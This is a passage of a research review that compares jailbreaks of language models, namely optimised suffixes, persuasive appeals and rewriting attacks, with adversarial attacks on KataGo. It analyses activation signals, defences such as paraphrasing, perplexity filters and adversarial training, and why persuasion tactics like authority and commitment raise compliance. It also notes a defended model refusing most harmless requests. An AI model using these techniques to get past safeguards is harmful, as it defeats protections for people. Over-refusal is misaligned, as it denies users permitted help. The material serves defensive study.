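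| Attack | Harmfulness before the reply | Refusal before the reply | Harmfulness during the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona prompt | High | Low | High |
| Repeated rewriting | Negative | High | High |
| Request hidden in code | Low | Low | Moderate |

A persona prompt works roughly like a suffix. The model registers the harm, but its refusal signal is weak. Rewriting the request has the opposite effect. Chua and colleagues think rewritten requests score as harmless because they resemble educational questions.

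The high refusal signal for rewritten requests is puzzling because the model answers them anyway. In Arditi and colleagues' experiments, adding the refusal direction was enough to cause a refusal. In ordinary use, the model may need both signals before it refuses, but Chua and colleagues did not test this by changing one signal at a time during the attack.

The results for Qwen were less distinct. At the layer they examined, persona prompts and rewritten requests both had moderate to high readings for harmfulness and refusal, and persona prompts were closer to plain harmful requests. Across all the layers, however, they report that rewriting also gave negative harmfulness readings on Qwen. The signals also look more separate at some layers than at others. In Llama, the two directions were closely aligned around layer 12 and diverged in the later layers.

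The return of the harm signal during the answer is good evidence that the activations reflect the kind of text the model is writing, but weaker evidence that the model registers a reason to stop. The new direction separates harmful answers from harmless ones, so a model writing harmful text should score highly on it almost by construction. The researchers also took each attack's reading at the token where its signal peaked, which favors high scores.

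These measurements also leave the comparison between suffixes and persuasion incomplete. Chua and colleagues left out GCG because Arditi and colleagues had already analysed it, but that analysis covered only one suffix and only the refusal direction. The rewritten requests also were not persuasive adversarial prompts from Zeng and colleagues' catalogue. Chua and colleagues counted how often prompts from the catalogue succeeded, but did not measure the two signals for them.

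### Why an earlier study found less harm

By contrast, *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Rimsky, 2024) compared 25 types of jailbreak on four models and found that most of them, including GCG, reduced the harmfulness signal. If so, suffixes and persuasion would both make a request seem less harmful to the model.

The choice of token may explain part of the disagreement. They measured activations at the tag that ends the user's message, which is one of the template tokens. Zhao and colleagues found that activations after the message mainly reflect whether the model will refuse, so the apparent drop in harmfulness may have been a drop in refusal.

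However, the researchers repeated the analysis with a direction averaged over all the tokens and got similar but weaker results. Token position is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, though averaging over many tokens could mix the two signals. The two studies also used different models and jailbreaks, and the measurements both made during jailbreaks are correlational.

In the same paper, Ball and colleagues extracted a vector from one class of jailbreak and used it to make other classes less effective. They suggest that different jailbreaks may share an internal mechanism. This is compatible with Zhao and colleagues' results if the attacks share only the last step, suppressing refusal. A suffix could do this directly, while a persuasive prompt could sometimes do it by first lowering the harm signal.

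Ball and colleagues' 2025 study provides more evidence that suffixes suppress refusal. They made 10,000 suffixes for each of four models and measured each suffix's "push", which is the request's projection on the refusal direction without the suffix minus its projection with the suffix. In the invented example, the push is 1.6 − (−2.6) = 4.2. Across 990,000 combinations of suffix and request per model, a push one standard deviation larger was associated with odds of success about 13 times as high on Qwen 2.5, 18 times as high on Vicuna, 35 times as high on Llama 2 and 3.6 times as high on Llama 3.2.

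Those figures measure universality, which is how well a suffix works on new requests to the same model. A larger push also predicted transfer from Llama 3.2 to Qwen 2.5. Too few attacks transferred from Qwen 2.5 to Llama 3.2 to show any relationship.

Ball and colleagues describe the refusal direction as a representation of harmfulness, but they computed it from activations at the final token of the input, which Zhao and colleagues found mainly represent refusal. Ball and colleagues' results therefore don't show that successful suffixes make the model register requests as less harmful. Suffixes also changed activations in other directions, and larger changes in those directions predicted success too when considered on their own. Ball and colleagues did not check whether any of these changes were along a separate harmfulness direction.

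### KataGo's mistake is closer to persuasion

KataGo usually predicted a win until shortly before the adversary captured its stones, so its assessment of the position was wrong. This prediction corresponds roughly to a language model's harmfulness signal, because both assess the situation, and KataGo's move corresponds to the language model's decision to refuse or answer. Any comparison with jailbreaks is an inference, because none of the activation studies involved KataGo.

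Under a suffix attack, the model usually still registers the request as harmful but complies anyway. In the cyclic attack, KataGo misjudges the position and also plays the wrong move. A persuasive prompt that makes a harmful request register as harmless likewise produces both a wrong assessment and a wrong action, so KataGo's failure is closer to persuasion than to the suffix in this respect.

Only some persuasive jailbreaks show this resemblance, though. In Zhao and colleagues' results, 58% of the successful persuasive prompts registered as harmless on Llama 2, 35% on Llama 3 and 25% on Qwen2. The rest registered as harmful, which is the pattern for suffixes.

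It is also harder to show that the language model has made a mistake. In Go, the final score proves that KataGo's estimate was wrong. But a persuasive version of a request that asks for a general explanation instead of detailed instructions may be less harmful than the original, in which case a lower harm reading would be correct. People would have to rate the harmfulness of the rewritten prompts before we could call a lower reading a misjudgement.

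It is also unclear whether the model's assessment causes its action. KataGo uses its estimates to choose moves when it searches, so a false estimate can lead directly to a blunder. For language models, the evidence is less consistent. Adding the harmfulness direction often caused refusals on Llama 3 but did so much less often on Llama 2 and Qwen2. According to Arditi and colleagues, *Representation Engineering* also found that strengthening a model's representation of harmfulness increased refusals even during jailbreaks. This supports a causal link in general but doesn't show that persuasive prompts succeed by weakening that representation.

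KataGo lowers its estimate only once it is too late to save the ring. A language model could still stop at any token after its harm signal returns, but in Chua and colleagues' experiments it kept answering the rewritten requests. If that signal does amount to recognising harm, the model first misjudges the request and then knowingly complies.

### Whether a direction is a belief

The harmfulness score, which Zhao and colleagues call the model's "belief", measures only whether the model's activations are closer to the average for harmful requests or for harmless ones. KataGo's estimate has a clearer meaning because developers trained the network to predict who would win. The researchers found the harmfulness direction by sorting requests into two groups and comparing the activations, and nobody had trained the language models to indicate harmfulness along it.

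However, there are good reasons to treat the direction as more than a label. It can classify a harmless request correctly even when a violent word makes the model refuse, so it isn't just detecting alarming words. Changing the activations along the direction also changes the model's answer to a direct question about harm. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 examples of compliance, the models began to answer new harmful requests, but the harmfulness scores of those requests hardly changed.

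However, a single harmfulness direction may be too crude to capture what the model registers as harmful. Zhao and colleagues computed a separate direction for each category of harm, then tried to make Qwen2 answer that requests involving hate, harassment or violence were harmless. Subtracting that category's direction succeeded 100% of the time, compared with 52% for the average direction across all categories and 32% for the political campaigning direction. A persuasive prompt might therefore score as harmless on a general direction but as harmful on the direction for its own category.

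The detector was also unreliable on unfamiliar text. On ToxicChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, it identified only 32% to 73% of the unsafe messages. The version based on Llama 2 had the highest detection rate, but it also wrongly flagged about 65% of the safe messages. Persuasive prompts are longer and less direct than the plain requests used to compute the averages, so some of their low scores may be the detector's errors rather than the model's.

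These scores are also not directly comparable with KataGo's estimate, because they come from a model's activations and the estimate is an output. KataGo's network might contain a signal that the ring is in danger even while its output predicts a win. Wang and colleagues found channels that distinguish a ring from a broken ring, but they did not establish whether those channels represent danger. Researchers could make the comparison more equal by looking for such a signal in KataGo or by asking a language model whether a jailbreak prompt is harmful. Zhao and colleagues asked their models that question about plain requests, but not about jailbreaks.

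## Whether the wording or the meaning does the work

Studies of activations have not yet settled whether a persuasive prompt succeeds because of its meaning. Researchers can also test this without examining activations, by changing the prompt in a controlled way and counting how often the attack still works.

### What a reason would have to do

Suppose a woman asks a pharmacist for a restricted medicine and says she is a doctor. If the pharmacist treats her claim as a reason, it should work about as well in different words. Her request should fail if she instead says, in the same tone and at the same length, that she is a tourist. A hospital identity card should help her more than her word alone, because it is better evidence.

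The same tests apply to a prompt. If it works as a reason, its effect survives rewording, disappears when someone changes the content but keeps the style, and varies with how strong a reason it gives. A prompt can be meaningful without passing all three tests. An instruction to answer in French works in almost any wording and stops working if someone changes "French" to "German", but it isn't evidence for anything. The first two tests can therefore show that a prompt's meaning matters, but to show that the model weighs that meaning as a reason, researchers would also have to vary how good the reason is.

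### Paraphrases and small changes

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tried to defend against GCG by having GPT-3.5 paraphrase each prompt, including the suffix, before the victim model received it. Zeng and colleagues later applied the same defence to persuasive prompts.

| Attack | Victim | Original prompt | After paraphrasing |
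|---|---|---|---|
| GCG suffix | Vicuna-7B | 79% | 5% |
| GCG suffix | Guanaco-7B | 96% | 33% |
| Persuasive prompt | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 92% | 34% |
| Persuasive prompt | GPT-3.5 | 94% | 58% |
| Persuasive prompt | GPT-4 | 92% | 60% |

Vicuna answered 5% of the harmful requests without a suffix, and Guanaco answered 31%, so paraphrasing removed almost all of the suffixes' effect. Paraphrasing also removed much of the persuasive prompts' success, but they kept more than a third of it on Llama 2 and about two thirds on GPT-4.

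The result for suffixes is partly trivial because GPT-3.5 usually left the meaningless suffix out of its paraphrase, so the victim model received little more than a plain request. For persuasive prompts, some of the drop may come from the paraphraser's refusals rather than the change in wording. Jain and colleagues noticed that GPT-3.5 sometimes returned a refusal instead of a paraphrase when it detected a harmful request, and Zeng and colleagues' paraphraser may have done the same.

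Changing a few characters at random is a fairer test, because it leaves most of the suffix in place. Robey, Wong and colleagues found in *SmoothLLM* (2023) that changing 10% of a GCG suffix's characters could cut its success rate on Vicuna and Llama 2 to below 1%. They call a suffix k-unstable if the attack fails whenever k or more characters change and works otherwise. This definition is a simplification, since some characters presumably matter more than others, but it reflects how much the attack depends on the suffix's exact form.

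Their defence sends several randomly altered copies of a prompt to the model and goes with the majority of the replies. Suppose that each copy independently has an 80% chance of being harmless to the model. With five copies, the chance that at least three fail to jailbreak it is

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.94

Zeng and colleagues tried three versions of this defence on persuasive prompts. The attacks' success rate stayed at 92% on Llama 2 with all three, and on GPT-4 it fell only from 92% to between 80% and 86%. A persuasive message is still readable with typing errors, so damaging the text does little to stop it.

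In *Talking Nonsense*, Cherepanova and Zou (2024) found that optimised gibberish is just as fragile when whole tokens change. They used GCG to find strings that made Llama 2 and Vicuna output a particular sentence. Removing or replacing a single token broke more than 70% of the working strings. The strings for the Llama 2 models usually contained punctuation, and removing it broke 97% of them. These figures may overstate how fragile a jailbreak suffix is, because reproducing an exact sentence is a stricter requirement than giving some harmful answer.

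The effect of retokenisation on Llama 2 doesn't fit the contrast between fragile suffixes and robust persuasion. Retokenisation breaks words into smaller tokens without changing their letters, so a person could still read the same message. On Llama 2, it cut the success of persuasive prompts from 92% to 24%, a larger drop than paraphrasing caused. On GPT-4, success fell only to 76%. Jain and colleagues found that retokenisation cut the success of GCG suffixes on Vicuna from 79% to 52%.

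Zeng and colleagues suspect that GPT models understand altered text better than the small Llama model does. If so, Llama 2 may have missed part of the argument, or it may have complied with an answer too vague to count as a success. Either way, the victim model must be able to understand a persuasive prompt, so whether the prompt still works after rewording depends on the victim as well as the prompt.

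### Why perplexity filters miss persuasion

A perplexity filter looks for text that a language model finds improbable. For a text of n tokens, x₁ to xₙ, the perplexity is

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁))

If the model gives every token a probability of 0.1, the perplexity is 10, as if the model were choosing among ten equally likely tokens at each step. If the probability is 0.0001, the perplexity is 10,000. Ordinary sentences have low perplexity because earlier words make the next word easier to predict, which is rarely true of a GCG suffix.

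Jain and colleagues set the filter's threshold at the highest perplexity in a collection of plain harmful requests. Across five models, at most 1% of the prompts with GCG suffixes got through. A simple version of the filter also wrongly flagged an average of 6% of ordinary instructions, and a version that checked short stretches of text flagged 9%. When the researchers changed the search to also reward low perplexity, strings that were both fluent and effective were hard to find, and the success rate soon fell below that of requests with no suffix.

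Zeng and colleagues did not test perplexity filters on their prompts, because persuasive prompts are coherent and have low perplexity. Such a filter can't detect a false credential or a bad argument in a well-written sentence.

Perplexity also doesn't distinguish working suffixes from useless ones. Cherepanova and Zou's optimised strings for Llama-2-7B had an average log-perplexity of 11.7, compared with 11.6 for random tokens and 4.1 for natural prompts. Perplexity therefore separates the two kinds of jailbreak by how they read, but it doesn't explain why either works.

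### Keeping the style and changing the content

To test content, researchers need pairs of prompts that differ in the appeal and in as little else as possible. Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025), in *Call Me A Jerk*, wrote such pairs for Cialdini's seven principles of influence, with Cialdini himself on the research team. They matched each persuasive prompt with a control of similar length, tone and context. Each prompt asked GPT-4o mini either to insult the user or to explain how to make lidocaine, a local anaesthetic that the researchers describe as a regulated drug. They ran 1,000 conversations for each combination:

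2 requests × 7 principles × 2 versions × 1,000 = 28,000 conversations

The model complied with 33.3% of the control prompts and 72.0% of the persuasive ones. Another language model judged compliance, and the researchers checked its judgements on a smaller sample.

| Principle | Insult: control | Insult: persuasive | Drug: control | Drug: persuasive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 31.9% | 72.4% | 4.7% | 95.2% |
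| Commitment | 18.8% | 100.0% | 0.7% | 100.0% |
| Liking | 28.3% | 49.6% | 99.9% | 99.6% |
| Reciprocity | 12.2% | 22.5% | 85.4% | 92.3% |
| Scarcity | 13.2% | 85.1% | 47.9% | 77.0% |
| Social proof | 90.4% | 95.8% | 1.0% | 17.5% |
| Unity | 2.1% | 46.5% | 29.6% | 54.2% |

In the authority test, both versions claimed that someone had assured the user that the model would help. In the persuasive version, that person was a famous AI developer, and in the control it was an unknown person who knew nothing about AI. Almost everything else stayed the same, so the difference in compliance must come from who supposedly gave the assurance. This is good evidence that the content of an appeal can matter.

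The controls, however, show that the rest of the prompt matters at least as much. All seven drug controls made the same request without the principle under test, yet compliance ranged from 0.7% to 99.9%. In the liking test, the model almost always answered the drug control, so praise could hardly have increased compliance. The average of 33.3% therefore reflects the particular controls the researchers wrote, not a stable tendency of the model.

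The size of the authority effect is uncertain for a related reason. Mentioning an ignorant acquaintance in the control may have made the model less willing to help, which could account for some of the gap between the control and the version with the famous name. The experiment couldn't test this because it had no version without an assurance.

Meincke and colleagues repeated the test with three more insults and two more drugs. The average effect across the larger set was 28 percentage points, and commitment was the only principle to keep its place in the ranking. They warn that even minor changes to the prompts might reduce their effectiveness.

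Meincke and colleagues now describe that study as preliminary. The follow-up, *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026), tested Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all of which reason in writing before they answer. Across 126,000 conversations about six regulated substances, persuasion raised average compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%.

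The new authority test had a better control. Both versions described a famous scientist and a stranger standing nearby, and only the person who asked the question changed. Compliance rose from 25% when the stranger asked to 35% when the scientist did. The scientist's name appeared in both versions, so its presence alone can't explain the increase. The model responded to the name's role in the sentence, which is part of the sentence's meaning.

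The average rise of 16 points doesn't apply to every harmful request. Meincke and colleagues chose substances that the models sometimes refused and sometimes explained, since an appeal can have no visible effect on a model that always does one or the other. Persuasion may be much less effective for requests that a model firmly refuses. In a pilot test with the larger GPT-4o after the 2025 study, persuasion increased compliance in only half the cases, because in the others the model already refused or complied nearly all the time.

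### Evidence or a familiar pattern

A model that responds to a famous name might be treating it as evidence about whether the request is legitimate, or it might be continuing a pattern from human text, in which people tend to do what experts ask. Meincke and colleagues favour the second explanation. They propose that models are trained on many passages in which a title or credential comes before agreement, and that training on human feedback then rewards cooperative replies.

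A claim is evidence of honesty only if honest users are more likely than dishonest ones to make it. Bayes' rule gives the effect:

new odds of honesty = old odds × P(claim | honest) / P(claim | dishonest)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that nine users are honest for every dishonest one, and that 2% of the honest users and 10% of the dishonest ones say a famous person supports their request. The claim therefore lowers the odds that a user is honest from 9 to 9 × 0.02 / 0.10 = 1.8. In this example, a model that weighed the claim properly would become more cautious. Anyone can type a famous name, so we have no reason to expect the claim to be strong evidence that the user is honest.

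In the 2025 authority test, the odds that GPT-4o mini would comply with the drug request rose from about 0.05 to about 20, or roughly 400-fold. The model's belief about the request may have changed much less than that, because a small change in belief can change a close decision. Even so, an AI developer's unverified assurance is poor evidence that a chemistry request is safe.

In the 2026 test, the famous scientist had died decades earlier, so the name was no evidence of who was using the model. The prompt placed the model in an imaginary scene, and the model may simply have continued the story in a way that suited a great scientist's question. If so, it responded to the prompt's meaning without assessing evidence about the user.

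People also learn to defer to experts without reconsidering the evidence each time. Such a habit can still be sensitive to the strength of a reason. A good pharmacist, for example, trusts doctors by habit but becomes suspicious when a credential looks forged. To look for the same sensitivity in a model, researchers could compare a famous chemist with a famous footballer, or an unsupported claim with one that the system has verified. Neither of Meincke and colleagues' studies did this, since they used only one persuasive version and one control for each principle. Their results show that content matters, but not whether the model is sensitive to the strength of a reason.

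In the 2026 study, the models sometimes identified flattery or another tactic as an attempt at persuasion in their written reasoning, yet all seven principles still raised compliance on average. Meincke and colleagues conclude that the susceptibility lies below the level of explicit reasoning. This is plausible, but all three models had reasoning switched on, so the experiment can't show how much reasoning helped them resist. The effect was smaller than in 2025, which could be due to reasoning, but also to the newer models, the different requests or the better controls.

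### Nonsense with usable structure

Optimised gibberish has some structure. Cherepanova and Zou built prompts for 800 target sentences from Wikipedia, news headlines, corporate emails and a collection of harmful text. The prompts for Wikipedia sentences often contained fragments such as "wiki", although that word never appeared in the target sentences. Prompts for headlines sometimes contained "news" or "title". The search apparently found tokens that the models associate with these kinds of text.

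The researchers also measured how predictable each token was from the one before it. This measure, conditional entropy, was 13.35 for random strings, 13.08 for the optimised prompts and 12.06 for natural ones. The optimised prompts were therefore about a fifth of the way from random to natural text:

(13.35 − 13.08) / (13.35 − 12.06) ≈ 0.21

The optimised prompts also formed their own cluster in the model's final-layer activations, separate from both random strings and natural prompts. But the visible hints don't explain which prompts worked. Optimised prompts shared about two tokens with their target sentences on average, and sharing more did not make a prompt significantly more likely to succeed.

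A fragment like "wiki" can make an encyclopedia sentence more likely without giving the model any reason to write one. The experiment's targets were also exact sentences, most of them harmless, so it doesn't show that jailbreak suffixes contain hints of the same kind. The models reproduced harmful sentences more often than headlines or emails, which suggests that their safety training had little effect on such unusual input.

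In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) searched for nonsense that could replace a particular readable prompt. For many ordinary prompts, they found an unintelligible "twin" that made the model respond similarly, and the twins also worked on other models. This lends some support to Zeng and colleagues' suggestion that a suffix might be a persuasive message in a form only the model can use.

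However, a model may process two prompts differently even when its replies are similar. *Evil twins are not that evil* (2024) cites research in which machine-made prompts and comparable natural text often took different paths through a model's layers. It also describes mixed findings on fragility. In one study, reordering the tokens damaged optimised prompts more than natural ones, while in another the result depended on the model family. The extreme fragility of GCG suffixes may therefore not extend to all optimised nonsense.

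### Readable prompts without reasons, and reasons found by search

A prompt can be readable without being an argument. Role-play, for example, can work without any claim that the request is justified. A role-play prompt would probably still work after careful rewording, because it relies on the model understanding the scene. But it wouldn't count as a reason, since it contains no consideration that could be made stronger or weaker. Zeng and colleagues found that fewer than 10% of their persuasive prompts overlapped with methods of this kind.

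Commitment, the most effective principle in both of Meincke and colleagues' studies, is another doubtful case, because having answered one question is not a good reason to answer a more dangerous one. In the 2026 version, the user first asked about an easier, related substance, and the model answered. Compliance with the real request that followed was 83%, compared with 47% when the request was made alone.

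The earlier exchange also made the persuasive version much longer than its control, so this pair was less closely matched than the authority pair. The model's own helpful answer was now part of the text it had to continue. GCG exploits the same feature of language models within a single reply, by searching for a nonsensical suffix that makes the model begin agreeably.

Newer optimisation methods can also find fluent attack prompts that perplexity filters detect less often than GCG suffixes. Fluency would make it hard to tell that such a prompt came from a search, but it wouldn't show whether the victim responds to the meaning or to an accidental feature of the wording. To find out, researchers would have to reword the prompt and change its content, as they would with a human-written one.

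Persuasive jailbreaks and adversarial policies also overlap, because an adversarial policy can use only readable appeals. Feng and colleagues trained a persuader against frozen victim models, and it is literally an adversarial policy because it chooses each message after seeing the victim's last reply. It succeeded 87.3% of the time on average across four models. How an attacker found an input therefore doesn't determine whether the input works through its meaning.

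### The Go strategy in other words

In Go, carrying out the same plan with different moves is comparable to paraphrasing a sentence. The cyclic attack still works when the moves change, since people can use it against several programs while choosing their own moves.

Wang and colleagues' pairs of boards provide an even clearer equivalent of a change in content. Breaking the ring could completely change KataGo's evaluation. These pairs are better controls than most pairs of prompts because the rules of Go determine how the change affects the position. Nobody can prove in the same way that two prompts differ only in the authority of the person asking.

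A single change can therefore defeat either the cyclic attack or a suffix, but the two are fragile in different ways. A person who understands the Go attack knows which stones the ring depends on and which don't matter. Changing one random token in optimised gibberish usually breaks its effect, and a reader can't work out how to repair it from Cherepanova and Zou's patterns. A GCG suffix can work on many different requests, but very little of the suffix itself can be changed.

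Persuasion is more like the Go plan here. A person can learn what an appeal to authority is and write a new one for another request or another model. Results vary, so the new appeal may not work, but the attacker knows what to keep when changing the words. The humanoid robots' adversaries are closer to suffixes on this point, since nobody has described which contorted postures make the runner fall.

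The Go attack still works when its form changes because KataGo responds to a recognisable kind of position, which it misjudges. The attack therefore passes the tests for meaning, but it isn't an argument, since the ring gives KataGo no good reason to neglect its own stones.

### Whether a lure is a lie

One could object that the cyclic attack does give KataGo a reason, but a false one. Surrounding the bait looks profitable, and KataGo then plays elsewhere because it evaluates its ring as safe. If the ring were safe, playing elsewhere could be sensible, just as answering a medical question could be sensible if the person asking were a doctor. On this view, the adversary deceives KataGo much as a user with a false credential deceives a chatbot.

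The comparison correctly describes the victim's mistake. In both cases, the victim misjudges the situation and takes a harmful action that might be reasonable if its assessment were true. A fisherman's lure deceives without a false statement, so the Go attack could be deceptive even though every stone on the board is real.

But the two errors can have different sources. A chatbot usually can't check whether a user is a doctor, so it may reason well from false information and still do harm. KataGo has all the information it needs on the board but wrongly evaluates the ring as safe, an error a competent person could correct by looking at the same board.

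Some persuasive prompts also work without deceiving the model in this stronger sense. In the 2026 authority test, the models had the whole scene, including the fact that it was imaginary, and no hidden fact made the famous scientist's question safer than the stranger's. The scientist's name still raised compliance. This resembles KataGo's mistake more closely than falling for a convincing false credential does, because the victim could have avoided the error without learning anything new.

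## What retraining, more computation and larger models change

Developers who learn of an attack can train the victim further on examples of it, let the victim compute for longer before it acts, or build a larger model. Researchers have tried all three on language models and the first two on the game agents.

### Retraining the runner and KataGo

After Gleave and colleagues retrained the humanoid runner, it could get past the fallen blocker, but new adversaries then tripped it. These adversaries also beat the original runner, so it had already been vulnerable to tripping. Retraining the runner only against the fallen blocker made it forget how to beat an ordinary one. Training it against both kinds of opponent worked better, but the ordinary blocker still won 57% of games, up from 48% against the original runner.

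In December 2022, KataGo's developers began a mild form of adversarial training, starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the cyclic attack was already under way. They raised the share to a few tenths of a percent as players found new versions of the attack. By May 2023, the original cyclic adversary lost all 50 games against a retrained KataGo using only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, with about half the computing power the original had needed. It won 47% of games against the retrained KataGo at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

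Tseng and colleagues attacked later versions of KataGo and tested two defences of their own. The table combines their results with the earlier ones.

| Victim | New attacker | Visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic, with a bigger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
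| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, which doesn't use a ring, KataGo needlessly gives the adversary two stones and plays as if it could capture one back. That capture would repeat an earlier board position, which the rules forbid, so a group of the adversary's stones that should have died survives. KataGo makes this mistake even though it trained under the rule and its network receives an input that marks the forbidden moves. The attack took 6% of the computing power used to produce the victim, but it works less well when KataGo searches more.

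KataGo's developer added positions from the gift attack and the latest cyclic attack to the training data in February 2024. The next adversary won by building a bigger ring. Human players can easily defend against all of these rings, and the advice for one works for the others. KataGo evidently learned to handle the particular rings in its training data without learning the general rule that a beginner picks up.

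Retraining made the attack harder for people, at least for a while. Kellin Pelrine needed more than 20 attempts to beat the December 2023 version with its new cyclic attack, and he won at 512 visits, according to *Positional adversarial training*, a page on the project's website. The bigger ring was easier to learn, and after two failures he used it to beat the same version at 4,096 visits. He reproduced the gift attack only against KataGo without search.

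### Nine rounds of attack and defence

To test whether KataGo's developers had used too few examples, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training an adversary and training the victim to resist it, for nine rounds. In each round, the victim played 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, to preserve its skill at ordinary Go.

The final victim beat all the earlier adversaries when it had at least a modest amount of search. But the adversary trained against it in the last round still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits, and was trained with about a quarter as much computing power as the victim. The researchers also trained a separate adversary that had never played the intermediate victims, using less than 5% of the victim's computing power. It also found a cyclic attack, and won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096.

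These results are less bleak for the defender than they look from the win rates alone. Finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as training the victim to stop them, so defending against a known attack takes relatively little. Tseng and colleagues think a Go program might become fully robust if it trained on enough attacks, but this would require a way to find them with much less computation.

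Researchers also replaced KataGo's network with a vision transformer to test whether the original network's design caused the weakness. With enough search, the new program played at the level of top human players, but an adversary trained against it won 78% of games. The original cyclic adversary, which had never played a program of this type, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. That adversary had also occasionally beaten Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. These results make self-play a more likely cause than the network design, although a deeper transformer might still behave differently.

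### Training a language model on one kind of jailbreak

Adversarial training has the same general form for language models as for other systems. Let θ be the model's weights, x a harmful request, and N(x) the set of altered versions of x that the defender considers. The loss L is high when the model complies and low when it refuses. The defender looks for the weights that minimise

average over x of [ max L(θ, x′) over all x′ in N(x) ]

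For each request, the model therefore trains on the worst altered version in the set. If N(x) contains only requests with suffixes, the formula doesn't require the model to refuse a persuasive version, and vice versa.

*MixAT* (2025) shows how much this matters by comparing versions of Zephyr-7B, a small open model. They include one trained on GCG suffixes by an earlier method called R2D2 and one trained on persuasive adversarial prompts. In the last column, a request counts as a success for the attacker if any attack in a wider set of tests worked on it.

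| Training | GCG suffixes | Persuasive prompts | Any attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 85% | 87.5% | 100% |
| GCG suffixes | 0% | 65% | 77.5% |
| Persuasive prompts | 55% | 2.5% | 77.5% |
| MixAT | 12.5% | 0% | 15% |
| MixAT with GCG suffixes added | 2.5% | 0% | 7.5% |

Training on either kind of jailbreak almost eliminated that kind and left the model much more vulnerable to the other. The model trained on suffixes became extremely cautious, answering only 30% of the requests in a test of harmless ones, yet it still complied with 65% of the harmful requests when they came with persuasion.

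However, the model trained on suffixes also resisted PAIR, the attack that repeatedly rewrites a readable prompt. PAIR's success rate fell from 97.5% to 7.5%. Since the persuasive prompts still got past this model, readability alone doesn't explain their success.

Zephyr-7B is also an unusual victim. The undefended version complied with 85% of plain harmful requests, so much of the improvement under any of these methods comes from teaching the model to refuse at all. After training on persuasive prompts, the model still complied with 17.5% of plain requests, and suffixes raised that rate by 37.5 percentage points. After training on suffixes, it complied with 7.5% of plain requests, and persuasion raised that rate by 57.5 points. The rates are all multiples of 2.5%, which implies a test set of only about 40 requests.

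MixAT starts with a persuasive version of the request, then slightly changes the lists of numbers that represent the tokens inside the model, in whatever direction most encourages compliance. The changed numbers usually match no real token, so they can stand in for a suffix and take less computation to find. The trained model resisted GCG well even though it had seen no suffixes in training. The two weaknesses are separate enough that fixing one doesn't fix the other, but a single round of training can reduce both.

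The 2.5% attack success rate against the model trained on persuasion resembles KataGo's success against its old adversary, because the test used the same catalogue of techniques as the training. PAIR, which adapts to the victim's replies, succeeded 15% of the time against this model. Training a new persuader against it would be closer to the Go experiments, perhaps using reinforcement learning, as Feng and colleagues did against undefended models.

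### Linking the harm signal to refusal

Training on examples of attacks is not the only option. Chua and colleagues designed HARC to repair the gap they had found between registering harm and refusing. It fine-tunes a model so that its harmfulness and refusal signals rise together. Write p_harm and p_refusal for how closely the activations match each direction, on a scale from −1 to 1. For a harmful request, the loss is

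L = max(0, 0.5 − p_harm) + max(0, 0.5 − p_refusal)

Suppose a prompt gives p_harm = 0.6 and p_refusal = 0.1, a pattern typical of suffixes. The loss is 0 + 0.4, and training can reduce it only by strengthening the refusal signal. For harmless requests, a similar loss pushes both signals down. HARC does the same for the first 32 tokens of the reply, where the harm signal often returns after a jailbreak.

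HARC reduced the average score for four attacks by a factor of 4.67 on Llama-3.1-8B and 4.75 on Qwen-2.5-7B. The score is an average rating of harmfulness, although Chua and colleagues call it an attack success rate. It is rescaled so that 0 means every reply was a clear refusal and 1 means every reply fully complied.

| Attack | Llama before | Llama after | Qwen before | Qwen after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
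| Persuasive prompts | 0.655 | 0.010 | 0.728 | 0.040 |
| Repeated rewriting (PAIR) | 0.470 | 0.060 | 0.748 | 0.140 |
| Nested fiction (DeepInception) | 0.245 | 0.010 | 0.637 | 0.010 |
| Request hidden in code (CodeAttack) | 0.350 | 0.290 | 0.417 | 0.340 |

The training data contained none of the persuasive prompts used in the test, so the protection learned from other harmful requests did carry over here. Some of that protection came from ordinary training. Training without linking the two signals, but with the example refusals and a safeguard for ordinary abilities, lowered the persuasion score to 0.130 on Llama and 0.360 on Qwen. Linking the signals accounts for the rest of the drop, and the models trained with it refused fewer harmless requests than the originals did.

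Requests hidden in code remained a problem because they barely activate either signal before the reply, which leaves little for HARC to strengthen. HARC should work better against suffixes, which usually leave the harm signal high, but Chua and colleagues did not test it against GCG. They also did not test it against attackers who know about the defence, and such attackers defeated the retrained victims in Go. Someone with access to the weights can undo HARC with about 160 harmful training examples.

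### More search for KataGo

Searching longer helps KataGo against the cyclic attack, but the benefit grows slowly. The adversary's win rate fell from 97.3% at 4,096 visits to 82% at one million and 72% at ten million. The last two figures come from 50 games each, so the five-game difference between them could be chance, but the overall fall from 97.3% is much too large to be chance. At ten million visits, one move takes more than an hour on a powerful home computer.

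KataGo's search relies on its network to evaluate the positions it reaches. If the network evaluates a doomed ring of stones as safe, a longer search mostly adds more wrong evaluations until it goes deep enough to find the capture. This would explain why additional search helps so little.

Search seems to pay off better after retraining. The cyclic adversary that won 65% of games against the December 2023 version at 4,096 visits won only 27% at 65,536. Win rates near 100% are hard to compare with lower ones, so it is fairer to use the odds of winning, p / (1 − p):

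original KataGo: from 36.0 to 2.57 in about 11.3 doublings of search, or 21% less per doubling

retrained KataGo: from 1.86 to 0.37 in 4 doublings, or 33% less per doubling

The two victims faced different adversaries, which may partly explain this. The adversary with the bigger ring still won more than half its games against a later version at 65,536 visits, so attackers can also find traps that work when the victim searches longer.

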